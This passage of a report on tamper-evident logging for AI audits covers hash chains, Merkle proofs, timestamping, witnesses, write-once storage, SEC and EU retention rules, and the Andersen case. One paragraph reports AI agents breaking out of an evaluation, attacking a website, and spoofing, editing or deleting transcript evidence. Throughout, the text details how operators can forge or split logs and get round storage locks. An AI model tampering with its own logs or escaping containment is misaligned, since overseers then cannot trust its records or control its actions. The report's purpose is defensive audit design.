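All these schemes assume that the logging machine runs as designed until somebody takes it over. A dishonest operator can copy A₀ before the first entry and derive every later key from it. Months later, the operator can rewrite any entry not yet sent to the trusted machine, recompute the chain and the codes, and hand over a log that passes verification. Schneier and Kelsey mention a computer run by a marginally trusted person as one possible use, but this works only if that person cannot read the keys in the computer's memory.

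Evolving keys protect an AI developer's log from hackers, and from an employee who gets access in June and wants to change the records from March. They don't protect the auditor from the developer, because the developer usually sets up its own logging.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that the party writing and signing the log may be dishonest from the first entry, which suits an audit better. Auditors keep that party honest by demanding proofs. These proofs are short with a Merkle tree but very long with a hash chain, because an auditor connecting one entry in a chain to the latest hash needs everything in between.

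With the four entries from before, the logger first hashes each entry separately, as aᵢ = H(0 ‖ mᵢ). It then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains:

p = H(1 ‖ a₁ ‖ a₂)  
q = H(1 ‖ a₃ ‖ a₄)  
r = H(1 ‖ p ‖ q)

The last hash, r, is the root, and it depends on every entry. The 0 and 1 at the front prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry.

Suppose the auditor holds r and asks whether the email to the journalist, m₂, is in the log. The logger sends m₂, a₁ and q. The auditor hashes m₂ to get a₂, combines it with a₁ to get p, and combines p with q. If the result is r, the entry was in the log when the logger computed r. This is an inclusion proof, or in the paper's term a membership proof. An altered m₂ would produce a different root.

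Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. With 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes using SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes.

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on four million log entries from their department's servers, which they replayed 20 times to make a log of 80 million. A proof for a randomly chosen entry averaged 3,100 bytes. A hash chain would have needed about 40 million hashes on average for the same proof, or 800 megabytes. The prototype's proofs were longer than the minimum, partly because each node in the tree also carries data for searches. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as the log itself. The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core and spent more than four-fifths of its time on digital signatures.

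### Consistency proofs and complete search results

An inclusion proof ties an entry to one root, but the logger may have computed that root from a rewritten log. An auditor who received a root in March and another in June also needs to know that the June log contains the March log unchanged. A consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof, shows this.

In the small example, suppose the auditor holds an old root from when the log had three entries, with a blank in the fourth place, and a new root that covers all four. The logger sends p, a₃ and a₄. The auditor recomputes the old root from p, a₃ and the blank, and the new root from p, a₃ and a₄. If both match, the auditor knows that the first three entries are the same in both versions of the log, without seeing any of them. If someone had edited m₂ in the meantime, the two roots would depend on different values of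 p, and no set of hashes could reproduce both.

These proofs only help if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper freely with the entries under it. Auditors can save effort by checking roots at random, since a logger who tampers regularly will almost certainly fail a check eventually. Auditors also have to compare the roots they receive, or the logger could show each of them a different log.

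Crosby and Wallach extended the tree to help auditors detect selective disclosure. Suppose the program that writes the log flags every external email. The logger then flags each point in the tree that has a flagged entry anywhere below it, and includes the flags in the hashes. When the auditor asks for all external emails, the logger can omit only branches without a flag, and the auditor can check this against the root. If a company left out a flagged email, its proof would fail. The method can't recover an email that the program failed to flag, but it would make it much harder to hand over a misleading selection from a sound log.

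### Logging software for AI systems

Most AI logging tools of 2026 use the simpler hash chain. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library for reviewers who must trace an AI-assisted conclusion back to its evidence. The library records six kinds of event: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision and a person's sign-off. Each event points to the ones it depends on, so a reviewer can work back from a stated revenue figure to the original ledger.

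Nakrani measured 22.42 microseconds to record each event, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add it to an ordinary list. Recording therefore takes about 93 times as long, but the time is still negligible compared with a call to a language model. Verifying 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Nakrani also ran 2,000 randomised trials, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events, and the verifier caught every change. As Nakrani says, this follows from the design, so the trials mainly show that the code works. None of them involved an attacker who recomputed the hashes. A chain that has lost only its last event would still verify, so the deletion trials presumably removed earlier events. In the same tests, recording 100,000 events took about four seconds, and a dishonest operator could forge a chain of that length about as quickly. Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave alone can't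 stop such forgery and leaves using an outside reference to future work.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers more of a model's lifecycle. Its log records technical events, such as the start of a training run or a change to a deployed system's settings, alongside approvals and waivers that staff enter with a reason. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers could use the log to find out which version was running, what settings it had and who had approved it, instead of piecing this together from emails.

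The proof-of-concept library chains entries with SHA-256, and its verifier reports the first entry that fails. Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead modest but give no measurements. They also say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, which is too strong a claim for a plain chain. Their wider design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, which could provide that assurance.

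*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents in which each record contains the hash of the record before it. Two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order and get different hashes, so the format prescribes one exact way of writing a record before hashing it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an adopted standard. Its August version still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems, although the EU postponed that duty in July.

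Under this rule, the chain does not protect the newest record until another follows it, so only a signature can protect the last record of a session, and signatures are optional. According to Sharif, a signed record takes about two milliseconds, nearly all of it for the signature.

The draft also specifies who should write the log and when. An agent with little or no verified identity may keep its own log but should declare that it does. For agents with stronger identity checks, a separate component such as a gateway should write the records and sign them with its own key. If a policy check blocks an action, the software must log the refusal at the time of the decision, because a later entry would not be evidence that the check stopped anything. A separate writer guards against a misbehaving agent, but if the company runs the gateway, the log is still an internal record, like the mail gateway's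 log in Zhao's case.

### Deleting personal data from a log

A log that nobody can alter without detection can conflict with privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in certain cases, to have an organisation erase data about them. An agent's log may contain many names, addresses and private messages, and removing any of them breaks the chain.

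The usual solution is to keep such data out of the chain. AuditWeave can store the hash of a source document in place of its text, and Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. A company that needs the full text keeps it in a separate store and can delete it there on request. The chain can still be verified after the deletion because it contains only the hash.

However, hashing alone does not always hide the data. Sharif writes that nobody can recover the original from its hash, which is true of a long document but not of an email address. Anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before hashing, storing that value with the data, and deleting both together.

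The company can also encrypt each text under a separate key and chain the encrypted version. Destroying the key then makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain intact. Schneier and Kelsey's chain is already computed over encrypted entries, but the trusted machine can derive all the keys from A₀, so permanently erasing a single entry would require encrypting it under an independent key.

If personal data have entered the log anyway, Sharif's draft replaces the record with a "tombstone" containing the old record's identifier, time and hash, and the reason for the deletion. The next record's link no longer matches the new text, so the verifier uses the old hash and accepts the mismatch. The auditor can see that a record existed but not whether it contained personal data or evidence of a violation. The chain doesn't protect the reason or the deletion date, because the next record's link refers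 to the original record. A company could add a new entry to the end of the log for every deletion, and the auditor could compare these entries with the erasure requests the company received.

Crosby and Wallach's tree allows a stricter arrangement, in which the auditor and the company agree on a rule for what the log must keep. The company can then delete everything else and use the flags in the tree to prove that each deleted entry fell outside the rule. In one test on the original four million entries, Crosby and Wallach kept only those from a single server, which removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree. These proofs, like those for searches, depend on correct flags. The company can't produce proofs for roots from within a deleted stretch, so auditors have to finish any checks that use those roots before the company deletes the entries.

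## Timestamps and log checkpoints held by outside parties

A hash chain or Merkle tree protects an auditor from the developer only if an outsider holds an earlier final hash or root, called a checkpoint. The protection depends on how often the developer sends checkpoints and whether the recipients compare them with each other.

### Haber and Stornetta's timestamps

Inventors used to prove the date of an idea with a laboratory notebook that was sewn, so that a missing page would show, and stamped by a notary from time to time. A digital file can be edited without leaving a trace. The simplest substitute for the notebook is to leave a copy of the file with a timestamping service, but the service could then read or lose it. If the customer sends only the file's hash, and the service signs it together with the date, the file stays private and the service has nothing to store. The service could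 still help a customer cheat by signing a false date.

Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) proposes two ways to stop a timestamping service from backdating documents. One is to link the certificates, so that each contains the hash and time from the previous request. To backdate a document to March, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other customers already received in March. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for theirs, and then the one after that. The service could then cheat only by inventing a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

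The other method needs no central service. The document's hash determines which people from a public directory must sign and date it. If a tenth of the people in the directory would sign a false date and the hash selects 25 signers, a forger would have to try about 10²⁵ versions of the document to find one that selected only such people.

*The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that a company called Surety has run a linked chain since 1995 and that the current hash was still appearing in the New York Times in 2018. To change an old entry unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that proving a document existed before some moment requires causing an event, based on the document, that others can observe, while proving it came after some moment requires including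 something in it that nobody could have predicted. An auditor could send the developer a random number each morning to include in the agent's log, so that nobody could have built that day's chain in advance.

Haber and Stornetta also suggested that a company hash every document it creates and timestamp only the daily list of hashes. They called many business documents "tamper-unpredictable" because nobody knows when they are created which ones will later look incriminating. Routine timestamping commits the company to their contents before anyone has a reason to change them. Much of an agent's log is tamper-unpredictable in this sense, but staff can see that a failed safety evaluation is unwelcome as soon as it appears, and could alter it before that day's timestamp.

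### Timestamp authorities

Commercial timestamps usually follow RFC 3161, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard published as *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001). The customer sends a hash, and the timestamp authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority must use a trustworthy clock and must leave the customer's name out of the token.

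The standard does not require the authority to link its tokens, so the auditor has to trust the authority to be honest and to keep control of its signing key. Anyone who stole the key could sign tokens for any past date. Adams and colleagues warn that nobody could then trust any token signed with it, including the genuine ones. The authority's list of issued tokens may help to tell genuine tokens from forged ones, and a customer can guard against the problem by getting tokens from two authorities.

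Keys and hash functions also weaken with age. A customer who needs a record for decades can preserve proof of its original date by timestamping the old token again with a newer method while the old method is still secure.

### Hourly checkpoints

Suppose an agent's harness sends the latest log hash to a timestamp authority every hour, and the token goes straight to the auditor. At 10:40 the agent emails a confidential file to a journalist. An engineer who notices at 10:50 can delete the log entry for the email and recompute the chain from that point, and the 11:00 checkpoint and all later ones will match the altered log. The engineer can do the same to any entry made since 10:00, but not to earlier ones, because the 10:00 checkpoint already depends on them. After 11:00 it is too late to remove the 10:40 entry as well, because the 11:00 checkpoint depends on it.

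Each entry is therefore exposed for at most an hour, or half an hour on average if events arrive evenly. A checkpoint every minute would cut the maximum to one minute but require 1,440 checkpoints a day instead of 24.

The best interval between checkpoints depends on who might tamper with the log. A manager may have no reason to alter a March entry until June, but an agent that can write to its own log may need only seconds. Tampering by agents has become a practical concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that outside investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Hourly checkpoints would expose edits to old transcripts, but not a change that an agent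 made to a new entry before the next checkpoint.

An operator who needs more time could also skip the 11:00 checkpoint and blame the network. The auditor and the operator should agree on the schedule beforehand, so that the operator has to explain any late checkpoint.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, the largest working system of this kind, protects websites with public logs of certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that the server's key belongs to the bank's domain. Without the logs, the bank might never find out if a careless or hacked authority issued such a certificate to a criminal. The system was first specified in 2013 as RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, later revised it as RFC 9162, an experimental protocol.

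Anyone can submit a certificate to a log. Certification authorities have a strong reason to do so, because browsers are meant to reject certificates that no log has accepted. The log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. Monitors, who may be domain owners or services working for them, fetch every new entry and look for certificates that the owner did not order. A bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the maximum merge delay before monitors can see it, or two days if the delay is 24 hours. The logs don't detect bad certificates, so a domain that nobody monitors gets little benefit.

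Monitors can also check the log by asking for a consistency proof between each new signed checkpoint and the previous one. For a log of n entries, the proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, according to Laurie and colleagues. For a log of about a billion certificates, that is 31 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Because the log operator signs its checkpoints, a monitor who finds two that conflict can prove that the operator issued both.

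These checks do not distinguish fraud from accidental corruption. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably from a hardware fault, corrupted an entry's hash in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certification authority DigiCert. The published checkpoint no longer matched the certificates, and DigiCert could not correct it without contradicting what it had already signed. An outside monitor noticed the mismatch, and DigiCert had to stop adding certificates to the log and open a replacement.

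An AI developer's log lacks two of the conditions that make this system work. First, browsers reject a certificate that the certification authority left out of the logs, but an agent's email arrives whether or not the harness logged it. Second, a bank knows which certificates it ordered, but few outsiders know what an agent was supposed to do, and the developer would rarely let them read the log.

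### Split views and witnesses

A consistency proof connects two checkpoints that the same reader holds. An operator could therefore present a split view by keeping two versions of a log, one with the email to the journalist and one without, and showing the first to a regulator and the second to the auditor. Both readers' checks would succeed because the operator would only append to each version. Laurie and colleagues concede that a split view defeats their auditing, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers could expose the split by comparing their checkpoints, which engineers call gossip, but the protocol does not specify how.

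A witness is an independent party that compares a log's checkpoints before anyone relies on them. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old checkpoint to the new one, and signs only if the proof is valid. An honest witness that has signed the version with the email will refuse the version without it, because no valid proof can connect the two. Readers accept only checkpoints with enough witness signatures.

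If there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, two conflicting checkpoints must have at least 2k − n signers in common. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator would need three witnesses to sign both versions. If readers required only three signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough. However, requiring more signatures makes the log more likely to stall. With four required, it stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

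Witnesses see only hashes, so a developer could use witnesses without revealing anything its agents did. A regulator or an insurer could easily serve as a witness, since it has to store only the latest checkpoint for each log.

### The SCITT standard

The IETF has extended the idea from certificates to signed statements about any product through its Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) project. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, on its standards track.

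A company signs a statement, such as a list of the components in a piece of software, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone who has the statement and the receipt can verify the registration later.

An AI developer could register a model's hash with an outside party, together with the model's score on a safety test. If the developer later quoted a better score for the same model, the auditor could point to the registered score. The receipt would not show that the developer had ever run the test.

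### The Agent Flight Recorder

A public blockchain can hold checkpoints in place of a chosen outside party. Many independent computers copy and extend this ledger under common rules, so no single operator can change an old entry. Publishing a checkpoint there is called anchoring.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for AI agents. For each action, it records, among other things, what the model proposed, which safety rule the software applied, who approved the action, what ran and what changed, but not the model's reasoning. The prototype chains the records, groups them into batches of, say, 100, and anchors one 32-byte hash per batch. The operator keeps the contents encrypted and can give an auditor the key to a single event.

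In tests on 10,000 simulated events, recording took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a blockchain transaction, a step that could run in the background in real use. A check on real agent runs showed the same pattern but covered only 38 events.

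Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with the log at ten positions. A hash chain alone missed an edit or deletion of the final entry, but adding Merkle trees made these changes detectable. Neither method could detect a fork, in which someone writes a second, internally valid history from a certain point onwards. Comparing the log with the anchored hashes exposed the fork at all ten positions. The fork test comes closest to what a dishonest operator would do, although the perfect score, like AuditWeave's, follows from the design.

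The cost of anchoring checkpoints depends mainly on the network. Anchoring 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100 events would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum itself but $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which bundles many transactions before settling them on Ethereum. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of entries would be exposed until the next checkpoint. A checkpoint every ten events would reduce that to ten seconds and raise the layer-2 cost to $22.95. These figures are projections from a test network with assumed prices, so actual costs could differ considerably.

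Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. The log shows a gap where a batch is missing, but not where an action bypassed the recorder. The anchored hash also can't restore the log's contents, so if the operator loses them and nobody else has a copy, the auditor knows that a log existed but can't read it.

### Comparing the three kinds of outside party

| | Timestamp authority | Transparency log | Public blockchain |
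|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the auditor must trust | The authority, for its clock and key | The log operator, or enough of its witnesses | The network, to keep running and not reverse old transactions |
| Cost per checkpoint | Low | Low | About $0.002 on a layer-2 network, $7 on Ethereum |
| Delay | One request and reply | Immediate promise, then entry within the maximum merge delay (in Certificate Transparency) | Until the network includes and finalises the transaction |
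| What the parties settle beforehand | Which authority | Which log | Which account and contract belong to the developer |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured only the blockchain, so the ratings of "low" are their judgement. They think a blockchain has an advantage in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral intermediary, but accept that a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. An AI audit normally starts with a contract, which can name a timestamp authority, so a blockchain will seldom be necessary. The developer could send its checkpoints directly to the auditor with the authority's timestamp tokens, and the tokens would also protect the developer if the auditor later misstated a date.

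### Rival logs and late entries

A dishonest developer could keep two logs from the start, one faithful and one without the awkward entries, and timestamp both every hour. It could then give auditors the clean log with a full set of genuine timestamp tokens. The timestamp authority could not warn anyone, because it saw only hashes and the tokens don't name the customer.

To prevent this, the parties have to agree on a single series of checkpoints, under a named key or account, before the audit period begins. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, if two checkpoints under one identity have the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. The developer then has to choose each hour which version to send, without knowing what the auditor will ask in December. It could still send the clean version every time. Brömme, whose paper proposes an architecture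 without testing it, notes that a compromised system could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute with a valid timestamp.

A checkpoint also establishes only the latest time at which an entry could have been written. Suppose the log records a manager's approval at 10:05 and the agent's email at 10:40, and both entries first appear under the 11:00 checkpoint. Someone could have added the approval at 10:55, after the email had gone out, and backdated it to 10:05. Hourly checkpoints could not reveal this.

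## Write-once storage and recordkeeping rules in finance

Write-once storage, often called WORM ("write once, read many"), preserves original records by blocking every command to overwrite or erase them before a set date. An outside checkpoint can expose a change to a log but can't restore the original entries. From 1997 until 2023, American stockbrokers who kept electronic records had to use write-once storage. It protects only the records that reach it, and in 2021 regulators announced that thousands of business messages at one of the largest firms had never entered its archive.

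### What brokers must keep

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its Rule 17a-4 sets out which records they must keep and for how long. As of July 2026, the rule's text in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires firms to keep core accounting records, such as the daily list of trades, for six years. They must keep bank statements, written agreements and business communications for three years. Both groups of records must be easily accessible for the first two years. Firms must keep founding documents and minute books for as long as the firm exists.

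The duty to keep communications covers everything the firm sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal memos. The duty depends on what a message is about, so the firm must keep a text about a trade even if an employee sends it from a personal phone.

The rule also requires a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party to promise in writing to give regulators the records if the firm fails to. The signatory must be able to access the firm's system but doesn't have to hold a separate copy of the records. A firm that hires a contractor to store its records remains responsible for them.

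### From optical disks to audit trails

When the SEC first allowed electronic records in 1997, it required a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format. It had optical disks such as CD-ROMs in mind, as the SEC (2022) recalled when it amended the rule. In 2003 it accepted other storage if built-in hardware and software prevented changes, and in 2019 it accepted software alone.

Brokers complained that WORM archives were expensive and served no purpose except compliance. Their working systems changed with every trade, so they copied records into a separate archive that was hard to search. The archive could show whether a record had been altered, but the SEC's own examiners usually asked for records from the working systems and checked the archive only when they suspected an alteration.

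Since 2023, firms have been able to use an audit trail instead of write-once storage. If a clerk changes the price in a trade record from $50 to $52, the system must keep the time of the change and the clerk's identifier, and be able to recreate the record with the $50 price. The same applies to deletions and to changes made by software.

Trade associations had asked the SEC for a looser standard, like the one that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, adopted in 2017. The CFTC required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a specific outcome that it could test. Under the SEC's standard, an examiner can pick a changed record and ask the firm to produce the original.

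That test works only for changes that appear in the trail. An administrator who could edit both the record and its trail could hide a change from the examiner. The rule calls for security measures and signatures to keep the trail reliable, but doesn't require anyone outside the firm to hold a copy or a hash.

The SEC also limited the audit trail requirement to finished records. A broker's list of trades may change all day, but only the final daily version needs a trail. A similar rule for AI developers could preserve every change to a final evaluation report but no record of earlier drafts or failed runs.

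Under either option, the system must automatically verify the "completeness and accuracy" of the storage process. The SEC intended this check to ensure that a record entering the system is stored in full, so it can't detect a message that never entered.

### Retention locks and administrators

Software WORM now mostly runs on ordinary disks, often in a cloud service. In Amazon's S3, for example, a stored file can have a retain-until date, and the service blocks permanent deletion until that date passes. A legal hold also blocks permanent deletion but has no end date. Companies use it when a lawsuit or investigation requires them to keep evidence beyond its normal retention period.

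S3 offers two versions of the dated lock, and they differ in how much they trust the customer's own administrators.

| Lock | What it blocks | Who can lift it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Permanent deletion before the date | Users with a special bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | Permanent deletion before the date, and any shortening of the period | No user, including the account's owner, except by closing the whole account |
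| Legal hold | Permanent deletion while the hold is in place | Users with permission to manage holds |

Governance mode protects records against accidents and tampering by junior staff. It is hard to reconcile with the SEC's 2019 interpretation, which accepts software only if it prevents erasure for the whole retention period. An auditor told that a log is in "immutable storage" should therefore ask which mode the company uses and how long it has used it.

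Even in compliance mode, an administrator can mislead an auditor in several ways. The simplest is to edit the record before uploading it, since the lock protects whatever is uploaded. An administrator can also upload a second version under the same name. The original is kept, but an ordinary request returns the newer file, so the auditor has to list all versions to find the original. An administrator can also add a delete marker, which makes a file appear to be missing although the locked version is still there.

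Other methods affect whole groups of records. The administrator can shorten the default period for future files, or switch off the default so that new files have no lock. If the company encrypted the files with a key it controls, deleting the key makes them unreadable even though the lock stays in place. On storage that a company runs itself, someone may be able to set the system clock forward until the locks expire, unless the system keeps a separate protected clock. Anyone with access to the disks can also destroy them.

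Locks can also fail by accident. In 2023 the SEC penalised JPMorgan's brokerage for mistakenly deleting millions of archived emails. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Penalizes JPMorgan for Deleting Electronic Communications* attributes the deletion to a vendor's error. The vendor had not properly applied the retention setting to one group of emails, so nothing stopped them from being deleted. An auditor could have found the fault earlier by trying to delete a test message from each part of the archive.

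### JPMorgan's missing messages

JPMorgan was also the first bank to reach a large settlement over off-channel communications, which are business messages that staff send outside the systems their employer archives. In December 2021 its brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million, and on the same day JPMorgan companies agreed to pay the CFTC another $75 million.

JPMorgan's brokerage admitted that its employees often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email between at least January 2018 and November 2020. The firm kept none of these messages, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021). The practice was firm-wide, and nobody hid it inside the firm. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the policy against it, also used these channels for business.

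The CFTC discovered the problem while investigating some of JPMorgan's trading. It had already ordered the bank to hand over certain communications when it received messages from a third party showing that JPMorgan's traders used texts and WhatsApp (CFTC, 2021). The bank should have produced some of these messages under the order. When the agency's staff raised this, JPMorgan told them it knew the practice was widespread and long-standing.

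No lock or hash in JPMorgan's archive could have revealed these messages, because they were on phones the bank did not control. However, each participant in a conversation usually has a copy, and an investigator needs only one copy to show that an archive is incomplete.

The SEC opened further investigations and invited other firms to report themselves. In September 2022 it fined 16 firms a total of $1.1 billion. The firms had collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of senior and junior bankers and traders, so investigators no longer had to wait for an outsider to supply a missing conversation. This method works only if people still have the messages, and some apps delete them automatically.

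The SEC (2026) counted 95 enforcement actions over off-channel communications, with $2.3 billion in penalties, since fiscal year 2022 began in October 2021. The CFTC had imposed more than $1 billion in penalties by August 2023, bringing the two regulators' total above $3.3 billion.

### Fines without proven customer harm

Critics of the off-channel cases object that firms paid enormous sums although nobody had shown that a customer lost money. The SEC's current leadership agrees. In an April 2026 statement, it said the cases identified "no direct investor harm" and did nothing to protect investors. It called them a misuse of the agency's resources, along with some cases about cryptocurrency and the definition of a dealer.

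In 2021, SEC officials argued that missing messages obstruct investigations. JPMorgan's brokerage had received subpoenas and requests in numerous investigations but frequently did not search employees' personal devices. It acknowledged that its failures had delayed the SEC's access to evidence and sometimes prevented it permanently. A senior enforcement official said the failures had hindered several investigations. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, also pointed to the 2013 foreign exchange scandal, in which traders had used unofficial channels to break the law.

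The obstruction argument is convincing for JPMorgan because the CFTC could point to messages it had demanded and not received. Nobody can check a lost message for signs of fraud, so if regulators had to prove customer harm first, a firm would benefit from losing the evidence. The argument doesn't settle how large the fines should have been. A text about a delayed meeting and a text about rigging a price are both business communications, and a penalty based on how widespread the practice was would be the same for either. The case for a heavy fine is strongest where the missing messages fell within an investigator's request.

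### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Paul Atkins, who became chair of the SEC in April 2025, promised to focus on "cases of genuine harm and bad acts" rather than technical recordkeeping violations, according to EIN Presswire's *SEC Enforcement*. Mondaq's *Securities Enforcement Under Chairman Atkins* has since described a retreat from the recordkeeping sweeps.

The agency's total enforcement activity has also fallen, from 583 actions in fiscal 2024 to 456 in fiscal 2025. More than half of the 2025 actions were filed before the change of president on 20 January, according to National Law Review's *Key Takeaways from the SEC Division of Enforcement’s FY2025 Results* (2026). The SEC (2026) reported in November that it filed 348 actions and obtained $343 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2026. Those penalties were less than a third of what it collected from the 16 firms in September 2022.

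Hodgkins argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the new policy departs from decades of practice, in which the SEC also enforced rules meant to prevent harm. Sullivan (2026) notes in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has not followed the SEC.

In July 2026, Rule 17a-4 still required firms to keep all business communications. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so future SEC leaders could act on messages that firms are losing now. But the rule may change, as Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the agency's rulemaking agenda includes possible changes to broker-dealers' recordkeeping. In late November, the SEC told the White House that it could soon propose lighter recordkeeping duties for investment advisers, which have separate rules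 (Corso, 2026, *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*).

Deliberately destroying records to obstruct an investigation is a separate crime, which the SEC's change of priorities does not affect.

### How long the EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs

The EU AI Act's retention duties for high-risk systems are much lighter. The provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months (Article 19). The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has the same duty (Article 26(6)). Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

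| | SEC Rule 17a-4 | EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum period | Three or six years for most records | Six months, unless other law sets a different period |
| Who keeps the records | The broker-dealer, even if it uses a contractor | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls |
| Storage technology | WORM, or an audit trail that can recreate the original | None prescribed |
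| Staff messages | Covered if they concern the business | Not covered |

Suppose an employer's high-risk AI system for screening job applications rejects an applicant in January, and she complains in September. If six months was a suitable retention period for that system, the employer may lawfully have deleted the log of the decision. An auditor who visits once a year could likewise find that logs from the first half of the year are gone, and should ask for a longer retention period in the audit contract or collect copies during the year.

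Article 18 of the Act sets a much longer period for technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years after the system goes on the market. Five years after launch, an auditor could therefore still read the provider's description of how the system worked, but might find no log of what it did.

If the employer runs the screening system on its own servers, it will usually control the log, but if the developer hosts the system, the developer may control the log and the employer may have nothing to compare it with. The two articles don't require both companies to keep the same log, or either of them to give a copy to an outsider. The articles also don't prescribe a storage technology, so a company could comply by keeping the log in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit.

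Financial institutions are a partial exception, because they must keep these logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law requires. A bank may therefore have to keep its log of an AI credit decision longer than an employer has to keep a similar log.

A European company that voluntarily used compliance mode would have to choose the retention period carefully. If it locked logs containing personal data for six years, it could not delete an entry when someone had a legal right to erasure. Encrypting entries with separate keys would solve this, as it does for a hash chain, because the company could delete a key instead of the entry. But a dishonest administrator could destroy evidence the same way, so an auditor would want each key deletion logged in an account that the administrator does not control.

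## Document destruction and the laws against it

A company can usually delete records on schedule without breaking the law, but deleting them because investigators are coming can be a crime. Much of the American law on destroying documents dates from 2002, when a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. By then the firm had almost entirely shut down, and Congress had passed broader laws.

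### How Andersen destroyed the Enron papers

Andersen audited and advised Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, and earned about $58 million from this work in 2000. The government's brief to the Supreme Court, *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States* by Clement, Wray and Collery, describes what followed. In September 2001 senior staff at Andersen discovered that their Enron team had approved an improper accounting technique that hid losses. They also found a $1.2 billion error in Enron's favour. In June Andersen had paid a record $7 million to settle an SEC case about another client, and it was under an order not to violate securities law again. On 9 October Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable".

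Andersen's document policy required staff to keep only what supported the final audit opinion and to destroy drafts and notes when an audit ended. The Enron team had mostly ignored it. On 10 October Michael Odom, a partner in Houston, urged staff to comply. If they destroyed something in the normal course and somebody sued the next day, he said, "that's great", because the material would be gone. Two days later Temple entered Enron in the firm's tracking system as a government investigation. Minutes later she emailed Odom to suggest reminding the Enron team of the policy. The policy also prohibited destroying related material once litigation, such as an SEC investigation, was threatened.

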